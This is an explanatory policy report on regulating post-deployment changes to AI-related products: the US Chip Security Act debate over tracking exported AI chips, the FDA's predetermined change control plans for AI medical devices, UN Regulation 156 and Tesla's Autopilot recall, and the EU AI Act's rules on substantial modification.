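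That is a good argument against kill switches, because any hidden way to disable a chip is also available to whoever discovers it or steals the key. The AMD microcode flaw shows that even a signature check a large company has used for years can fail. But a ping doesn't disable anything, and it needs no hidden access. The Fund argues that the owner would control the software, and it quotes Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It also argues that the software would run separately from the owner's work and that Nvidia's remote attestation already uses the same secure channels.

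Opponents often bring up the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys and listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that an AT&T researcher found a major design flaw in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

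The flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze found in Clipper let users keep the government out. The Center wrongly describes it as one that let unauthorised people in through the backdoor. Each Clipper message carried a field that let investigators recover its key, and the receiving chip tested the field with a checksum of only 16 bits. About one random field in 65,536 would pass, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted a useless one, and then talk in private. For the Chip Security Act, this is a warning more about evasion than about intruders, because a mechanism that serves the government against the wishes of the person holding the device gives that person a reason to break it.

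The Fund has the stronger argument about the technology. It points out that Clipper needed new hardware, relied on a secret algorithm and was designed to reveal what people said. A ping reveals only a chip's approximate location, not what the chip is doing.

The comparison is stronger on trust. Nvidia signs its own firmware, so it can already add almost anything to a chip whose owner accepts its updates. The Act would give the US government a say in how Nvidia uses that power. Operators of a data centre in Riyadh or Jakarta can see that their chips answer pings, but they can't easily confirm that this update, or the next one, does nothing else. Publishing the ping software's code would help because outsiders could inspect it, but I know of no version of the bill that requires this.

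The industry also worries that losing foreign buyers' trust would hurt sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law, and foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth came while the US was restricting exports and before any tracking law existed, so it is better evidence about the effects of restrictions than about those of tracking. Supporters expect tracking to allow more exports, because Washington could approve sales to countries it now considers too risky. Cotton's text called for Commerce to recommend such relaxations but didn't require it to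 grant any.

### What Nvidia told Congress

The industry has also argued that tracking might not work. In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff say Nvidia told them in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the results would be easy to fake.

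Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, gives a different account. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The claim therefore rests on Foster's word, and he has an interest in the bill passing.

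Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, so that the Commerce Department could audit the chips' locations. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia can therefore locate the chips of customers who cooperate, but this doesn't show whether the tool would still work if a customer tried to deceive Nvidia, which was the other half of the company's objection.

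Foster has also given opponents a reason to see tracking as a first step toward controlling whether chips can run. His original plan, which Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described in 2025, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. He dropped that from the joint bill, but he intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027.

### Where the bill stands

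Supporters have attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version included the measure by November 2026, when a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, drew new attention to smuggling. (Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.) The White House had not endorsed the measure at that point, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

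On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to people familiar with the talks, and the text had changed little. By Eastland's account, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET's researchers had judged inventory software not secure enough, so the act's effectiveness would depend heavily on which of the two Commerce chose.

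Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the Chip Security Act was not law. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

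## Changes approved in advance: the FDA's rules for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices, including whether their models work, before hospitals can buy them. Since December 2022, it has had explicit authority to approve some later changes in the same review. The maker lists these changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), along with the tests that each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker does not need further approval to release a listed change that passes its tests.

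### Evidence about one version

A maker applies to the FDA with test results for one version of its software. For example, the software might look for strokes on brain scans, having been trained on scans from three hospitals. A year later the maker may have scans from thirty hospitals. Retraining the model on them would probably make it more accurate overall, but might make it less accurate for elderly patients.

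*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. The FDA's own list, which the agency warns is incomplete, had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. About 96% took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Of the rest, 40 were new kinds of device (the De Novo route) and 21 were high-risk devices that needed full premarket approval.

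The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in what the device is for. For devices with premarket approval, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. For smaller changes, the maker mainly has to keep records.

Retraining is usually meant to change a device's answers, so it will often require a new submission. A maker without a plan can file a submission for every retrained model, or combine several improvements into one submission while doctors keep using the old model.

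### The three parts of a plan

The FDA suggested these plans in 2019. After Congress wrote them into law, the agency gave detailed instructions in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). An August 2025 edition with the same title is now in force. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports only one change, the removal of references to Biden-era AI policy. A plan still has the same three parts. The new edition also keeps the decision flowchart and example scenarios that Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

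The first part, in the 2024 text, is the description of modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Three kinds are usually suitable:

- better performance, after retraining on new data of the same type from the same kinds of patients
- new inputs, such as scans from another make of machine
- use in a particular group of patients whom the device already covers, once the maker has enough data about them.

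The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person will approve each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will handle data, retraining, testing and release for each change. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. The FDA also asks how the maker will handle repeated use of the same test data. If developers try twenty versions on one set of cases and keep the best, that version may have scored highest by chance.

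The protocol lists the parts of the model that retraining may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. It also sets the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The maker must compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Finally, the protocol describes how the maker will install the update, revise the label, tell users and watch for problems.

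The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together, which matters because changes can interact. Suppose a plan allows a maker to retrain its model and to support a new brand of scanner. Each change might be harmless alone, but a model retrained only on images from the old scanner could do worse on images from the new one.

### Changes that a plan can't cover

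The law requires a device to keep its intended use, so a plan can't change the device's purpose. The FDA generally also wants the device to keep its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software. A change that is acceptable in one device's plan may be too risky for another's, and some changes are unsuitable for any plan.

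The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version to patients |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detecting more of them after retraining, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
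| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound scans | Detecting abnormalities more accurately after retraining | Claiming better performance in some of the children it already covers |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |

A reference standard is the answer the maker accepts as correct for each test case, such as the agreed opinion of three specialists. The ventilator company had permission for its change, but it couldn't follow the protocol because it had to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. So the FDA would want to review the result, however good it looked.

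If a maker releases a significant change outside its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that nobody may sell. The FDA can ask a court to stop sales or have the devices seized. The maker can apply to amend the plan, but the FDA expects to review most amendments as it would a change to the device, so a company can't lower a pass mark after a disappointing test without telling the FDA.

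### One update from start to finish

The FDA's example of monitoring software for intensive care shows how the pass marks work. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA uses letters instead of most numbers, so all the figures below are illustrative.

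The original device detects 90% of unstable episodes, which is its sensitivity, and raises a false alarm in 20% of stable periods. The plan permits a retrained version on two conditions:

- Its sensitivity is less than 3 percentage points below the original's, so it must be above 87%. Statisticians call the 3 points a non-inferiority margin.
- Its false-alarm rate is below 20%.

The maker tests each version on 2,000 unstable episodes and 5,000 stable periods, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result. For a rate p measured on n cases, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To allow for chance, the bottom of the sensitivity interval must be above 87% and the top of the false-alarm interval must be below 20%.

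| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes detected | 1,780 of 2,000 (89%) | 1,760 of 2,000 (88%) |
| Interval for sensitivity | 87.6% to 90.4% | 86.6% to 89.4% |
| False alarms | 700 of 5,000 (14%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Interval for false alarms | 13.0% to 15.0% | 9.2% to 10.8% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

(This treats the original's 90% as exact. A real plan would also allow for uncertainty in that figure.)

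Version A passes, so the maker releases it without having to show the FDA the results first. The maker also puts the new performance figures on the label, informs users and records the change. Version A misses 110 of every 1,000 episodes, while the original missed 100. By authorising the plan, the FDA accepted in advance a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms. False alarms can lead nurses to ignore real ones.

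Version B has the fewest false alarms, and its measured sensitivity of 88% is above the limit. But with 2,000 episodes the maker can't rule out a true sensitivity below 87%, so it must record the failure and keep version B off the market. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test computer that corrupted some recordings.

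If version B had scored the same 88% on a larger test of 8,000 episodes, the interval would have started at 87.3% and version B would have passed. But the maker can't switch to a larger test after seeing the first result unless the plan allows it, because a company that could keep testing until it got a good result would eventually get almost any version to pass.

The 3-point margin is measured from the original device, as in the FDA's example. If each version only had to come within 3 points of the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to about 75% even if every version passed its test. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its device with this one must likewise use the version the FDA reviewed. It can use a later version released under the plan only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

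The FDA also considers a case in which the maker finds that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The FDA would require a new submission before the maker could advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

At least one product has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

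### Updates that install themselves or differ between hospitals

The FDA will consider plans in which software changes its own model without a human decision, but it regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit what an automatic update can do, and recommends that they discuss such plans with the agency before applying. For instance, the monitoring software could adjust its own alarm threshold within a narrow range and leave larger changes to an engineer. The FDA also asks how the maker will check, after an update, that critical features such as alarms still work.

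A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. In one of the FDA's examples, ventilator software gets a retrained model only at the sites where that model applies. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the label should describe site-specific changes.

Local versions may suit each hospital's patients better, but problems with them are harder to notice. If software runs at 200 hospitals and gets worse at one, its average performance across all 200 will hardly change. A maker that relies on the average could miss the problem for a long time, and a hospital with few relevant patients may not see enough errors to recognise a pattern.

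The FDA is less strict about undoing an update. It asks whether the maker has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable", and whether users can refuse an update, but it doesn't require either. A maker whose devices have rollback protection would need to plan how to restore an earlier version, perhaps by signing the old model again under a new version number.

### How many devices have a plan

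*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found predetermined change control plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology products, and US companies made 17 of the 28.

Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report that only 15 AI devices had plans by the end of 2024, out of 53 devices of all kinds. The first study counted 28 AI devices in one year alone, so the two counts can't both be right. The first study's figure is easier to check because it is broken down by specialty and country, but the disagreement suggests that even researchers have trouble finding out which devices have plans.

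By 2026, most makers of AI devices were still not using plans, according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. They called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

One likely reason for the low use of these plans is that a maker must choose its changes, tests and pass marks before seeing the new data. Another is doubt about the benefit. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported that little was known about whether the plans save companies as much time as they had hoped, and expected some to wait and see. Many companies may be leaving their models alone, so low use doesn't mean that they are changing their devices without permission.

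The FDA recommends that a device's public summary list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must reach, though makers can leave out trade secrets. Public summaries often omit more basic facts. In the study of 168 devices, fewer than half of the summaries gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the data, and only 15.5% gave race or ethnicity. Without those details, an outsider can't tell which groups the original version worked for, or whether retraining has made it worse for any of them.

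There appear to be no published figures on how many updates makers have released under their plans or on whether patients do better as a result. The Fibresolve paper is useful on one product's diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't establish that anyone's treatment improved.

### Approving a test before seeing the result

Supporters say the usual process doesn't suit AI. Carvalho and colleagues argue that approving one fixed version overlooks that a model can improve with data from real use and may become outdated if it isn't updated. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, the queue for review could delay improvements that would help patients. Supporters less often mention that a plan makes the maker set its pass marks before it knows the results, when it has less reason to choose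 convenient ones.

The opposing worry is that the device in use will gradually become something the FDA never examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this worry about algorithms that continue to learn. The FDA authorises the method, but the maker applies it and decides whether the new version has passed. If the maker later submits another change to the FDA, it should summarise the updates released under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate.

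The FDA relies largely on makers' own tests in ordinary submissions too, so a plan changes less than it might seem to. But FDA reviewers read the results in an ordinary submission before any patient is exposed to the new version, whereas under a plan the maker keeps them in its own records. The FDA then depends on inspections and reports of harm to discover a badly run test, and it has less capacity for inspections than it did. A ProPublica analysis, cited by The FDA Group, found that the agency lost more than 400 workers who support inspections between the start of the Trump administration and August 2025. The centre that reviews most devices had lost over 20% of its staff. These losses make plans more attractive to the agency but also harder for it to supervise.

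The case for plans is strongest for changes like the one to the monitoring software, where a few numbers capture most of what matters and a good test set exists. It is weaker for devices that write text, such as a summary of a patient's history, because a summary can be wrong in far more ways than an alarm can. (The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, and *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) compares the two systems.)

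Makers may also use another language model as a judge to grade a medical model's answers and choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's instructions for plans call for justified reference standards but don't specify how reliable such a judge must be. If the judge and the new model make the same mistakes, an update could pass every test in the plan and still give doctors bad advice. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests that AI judges, like human ones, should be independent, and asks how to evaluate an AI that supervises another. The discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence would justify a change that a judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes a separate clinical evaluation of any such change, though nobody has tested whether that is practical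 for every update.

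## Software updates to cars on the road

A carmaker can send new driver-assistance software to two million cars in the United States without asking any authority first, but in Europe and China it often needs permission. In all three places, the manufacturer usually decides what kind of update it is making, and nobody can reliably tell whether a repair has made the cars safer.

Driver assistance here means features that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises, which engineers call Level 2. The manufacturer puts a new version of the software on its servers, and the car downloads it over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, checks the manufacturer's digital signature and installs it, usually while parked. Some cars have enough memory to store the new version alongside the old one and switch to it at the next start.

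European authorities approve each type of car by testing samples and reviewing the design, and the manufacturer commits to making every car match the approved type. A software update after sale can change a car so that it no longer matches.

### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156 came into force in January 2021 to deal with this problem, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the approval, and mentions that manufacturers intend to add driver assistance to cars already registered. According to an unofficial copy, Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the regulation covers vehicles that permit software updates, including cars, lorries, trailers and tractors.

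A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it designs, checks and sends updates. An approval authority audits these procedures, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The authority checks whether the company can reliably decide which updates need examining, but doesn't examine every update itself.

The company must also keep a record of each update. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) lists nine entries for this record, including the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, which of those functions have type approval, whether the company asked for approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

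The RXSWIN, or "Regulation X software identification number", links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the UN regulation under which an authority approved the relevant part of the car. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation No. 79. The first part of the number refers to that regulation and the second to a particular version of the steering software. When a software change leads to a new or extended approval, the manufacturer has to assign a new number. An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic port that garages use.

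Anyone who could edit the number could make a car with unapproved software look approved, so the manufacturer must protect the number and show the authority how it does so. Even a protected number is weaker evidence than the fingerprints in an attestation report, because the manufacturer assigns it instead of calculating it from the software. The regulation therefore also requires a procedure for checking that the car's software is the version the number identifies.

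Manufacturers need not store the number in the car if they declare their software versions to the authority. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal to revise these provisions as under formal review in August 2025. Its *UN R156* interprets the revised rules as requiring a number for every approval assessed during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates to that system.

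### One update, from design to installation

Suppose a carmaker wants its lane-keeping system to follow sharper bends. (The figures here are invented.) According to the approval documents, the system steers with a sideways acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared, and the new version would raise that to 2.5. At 100 km/h, the radius of the tightest bend it could follow would fall from about 390 metres to about 310.

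Engineers write and test the new version and work out which other systems depend on it. The manufacturer then checks whether entries in the approval documents need to change, whether the earlier test results no longer cover the car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects the approval. All three are true here, because the 2 in the approval documents becomes 2.5 and the earlier tests did not include the tighter bends. So the manufacturer applies to extend the approval, the authority or its testing service examines the new results, and the software gets a new number.

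If the update only changed the colour of the lane markings on the screen, the answer to all three questions would be no. The manufacturer could write down its reasons and release the update without telling the authority.

Next it lists the cars that should receive the update and checks whether each has compatible hardware. A car with an older camera might not see far enough round the bend, for example, and would have to keep the old version. Owners of compatible cars receive a message that explains the update's purpose, what will change, how long installation takes and which functions won't work in the meantime.

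Installing new steering software in a moving car isn't safe, so the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car until installation has finished. The battery must hold enough power to install the update and to recover if installation fails. In that case, the car must restore the previous version or put itself into a safe state. The owner must be able to find out afterwards whether the update worked.

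The recovery rule covers only failed installations. If an update installs correctly but makes the car steer badly, the regulation doesn't entitle the owner to the previous version, and the manufacturer has to send another update.

The procedure depends most on the manufacturer's own answers to the three questions. Approval authorities must check these answers periodically, especially where the manufacturer chose not to notify them, but they may check only a sample. If a manufacturer wrongly classed the steering change as minor, cars could run it for months before anyone outside the company checked that decision.

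### Permission in China, recalls in the United States

China gives manufacturers less discretion over updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry (MIIT) and market regulator (SAMR) issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and remote updates. The notice requires manufacturers to file an update with the ministry before releasing it. If the update changes the technical parameters on which the ministry approved the car, the manufacturer must get the approval changed first. Manufacturers also need the ministry's permission to add automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself in at least some conditions.

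That March, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. In April, the ministry called in carmakers and, as Reuters reported, told them to stop using remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval. A compulsory national standard for software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation No. 156, it requires a management system and a way to recover from failed updates.

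China still needs recalls too. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not recognise some extreme situations or warn drivers about them. It fixed the cars with a remote update. Many of them had left the factory before the February notice, so the recall is poor evidence about whether filing works.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later examine the basis for that certification. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's notice of an audit into how Tesla had certified them, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is dated the same day.

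If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must file a recall, notify owners and repair the fault free of charge. The word "recall" is misleading for software faults, since the car may be repaired without leaving the owner's driveway.

| Update | Countries that apply No. 156 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours on the display | Manufacturer records its reasons | Manufacturer files it with the ministry | No federal approval |
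| Change to approved steering assistance | Authority extends the approval first | Ministry changes the approval first | No federal approval |
| New Level 3 driving function | Authority approves it first | Ministry approves it first | No federal approval, though some states require permits |
| Repair of a safety defect | Same checks as any other update | Manufacturer also files a recall with SAMR | Manufacturer reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it |

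As with medical devices, requiring advance approval can delay good updates as well as catch bad ones. The US system does not delay repairs this way, so Tesla's Autopilot recall is a useful test of how much time skipping advance approval saves.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, the oldest built in October 2012, over a defect in Autopilot. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that in certain circumstances "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The software worked as Tesla had designed it, but the design let drivers stop paying attention. Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

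The investigation began in August 2021 with eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. Tesla didn't accept the agency's analysis, but said it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

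The repair had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- An optional setting makes the car cancel cruise control as well as Autosteer when the driver turns the wheel.
- The car demands more attention when it approaches traffic lights and other controls away from motorways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
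- On two models, warnings appear in larger type and higher on the screen.

The first item addresses a confusing feature of the old design, in which a driver who nudged the wheel could switch off Autosteer without noticing, while cruise control kept the car moving at speed. With the new setting, the car slows down, which alerts the driver that Autosteer is off.

Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December. Two days later, new cars were leaving the factory with the repair, and by 12 December the company was ready to start sending it to cars on the road. It planned to mail owners the legally required letters in February, about two months later.

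NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 vehicles, or 89.7%, as remedied in the first quarter of 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8%, which left 23,728 vehicles not yet remedied. The count includes any cars that were inspected and didn't need the repair. Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach so many cars so quickly.

But the investigation had lasted 28 months before any of this happened. Remote updates shortened only the last stage, from months to days. Before that, NHTSA still had to collect crash reports, get data from Tesla and persuade the company to act.

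### Did the repair work?

On 25 April 2024, four and a half months after the recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one into the repair. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in repaired cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. Nine of the crashes were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had overridden the steering while cruise control stayed on.

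The optional setting is meant to prevent that last kind of crash. It was off by default in cars that received the repair by download, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had it on. Nobody can tell whether the setting failed or the drivers weren't using it until someone matches Tesla's answers to the five crashes.

The agency's test centre also covered the cabin camera and compared cars before and after the repair, finding no difference in when driver warnings began. This matters most for cars without a cabin camera, which have to monitor the driver's attention in other ways.

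Twenty crashes could occur even if the repair worked, because the count also depends on the distance driven. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such crashes used to happen once every 10 million miles on Autopilot. Twenty crashes in 200 million miles would then mean no improvement, while 20 in 400 million would mean that the rate had halved. The count also varies by chance. If the repair had no effect and 20 crashes were expected, the count would usually fall between 11 and 29 (20 ± 1.96 × √20), so even a drop to 12 could be luck.

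NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage in cars with and without the repair. Tesla released the repair gradually, so both groups were on the road in the same weeks. Comparing them is better than comparing one winter with the next summer, but the groups may still have differed in hardware or in how their owners drove. A manufacturer could remove that doubt by choosing at random which cars get an update first. This needn't delay a repair much, since companies already release updates in stages.

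Tesla also kept changing the software. It released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and crashes in turn lanes at high speed, and NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall. Tesla also changed part of the repair itself, adjusting how the car checks the driver's attention just after Autopilot comes on. Easy updates made the repair fast, but they also make its effect harder to measure, because any fall in crashes could be due to the recall or to one of the other updates.

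The record kept under Regulation No. 156 also wouldn't have shown whether inattentive drivers crash less often after an update. It confirms only that the update passed the manufacturer's own tests.

NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to its inquiry as of late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a separate investigation of Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, to the stage that usually precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

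The Summon investigation ended in April 2026. It covered about 2.59 million cars that owners can move around a car park with a phone app. Most of the reported crashes were low-speed collisions with parked cars, gates and garage doors. Tesla had sent a series of updates, nobody had reported an injury, and NHTSA saw no need for further action, though it said that closing the case didn't mean no defect existed. In June it also closed an investigation into Tesla's power steering, citing Tesla's recall (Quartz, 2026). NHTSA set out to check whether the software repair to Autopilot worked, but such checks aren't automatic.

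NHTSA did so again in November 2026, with the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo had finished a software repair in November 2025 after its cars committed violations around school buses. CBT News reports that NHTSA is now examining the repair in 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after it was complete. This case should be easier to judge than Tesla's because it doesn't involve a driver's attention, and a camera can record whether a car stopped for a school bus.

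## When a change makes a new system: the EU AI Act

A carmaker usually decides for itself whether an update is minor, and the EU's AI Act leaves a similar decision to companies that change AI products. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the EU now has two tests for whether a change legally creates a new system or model. For high-risk AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the test is whether the change affects the system's compliance or its purpose. For general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that companies use to build many products, the European Commission mainly looks at how much computation the change took.

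### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also usually high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers accuracy, data, documentation and human oversight, among other things. For most purposes on the list, the provider does this assessment itself.

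*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives two conditions that a later change must meet to count as a substantial modification. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The Act then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

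Planned changes are exempt. If a system keeps learning while in use, a change in its behaviour doesn't count as making a new system if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that FDA reviewers can reject a plan that is too broad. A provider that assesses its own hiring software decides for itself how much to include in the plan. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment means fewer new assessments later.

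CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources (HR) department then uses the program to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. If nobody anticipated these changes in the first assessment, they are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

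- The retailer uses the program for all its job openings.
- It retrains the program periodically on the last twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the program with a newer version.

Whether the plan allows a retrained version depends on which limits it sets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program used to shortlist 30% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, and after retraining it shortlists 34% of the men and 27% of the women. The overall rate has hardly changed, so a plan that only set a target for that rate would allow the new version, but a plan that limited the gap between the sexes to 5 percentage points would rule it out.

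### Whoever makes the change becomes the provider

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The vendor must supply information and technical access. But according to CERRE, the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know that its product has become a new system.

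A company can also become a provider without altering any software. If it uses a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg go further in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arguing that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results.

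CERRE is less sure about staff who use a chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves, and worries that a strict reading would turn many ordinary users into providers. The Act plainly lists screening as a high-risk purpose, so Hacker and Holweg are probably right about their example. Summarising is less clear, partly because the Act lets providers classify some preparatory tasks as not high-risk. Software agents make the problem harder, since an agent with access to a company's files might compare candidates as part of a larger task that nobody thought of as hiring.

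The test also covers only one system at a time, although systems affect each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The monitor raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first program rated high-risk. The maker of the risk program retrains it under a plan from the program's first assessment, and the program becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

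Some patients who were rated high-risk might now be rated low-risk, so the monitor would wait longer before raising the alarm for them. The monitor's maker tested it with the old ratings. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's combined system may have become less safe.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

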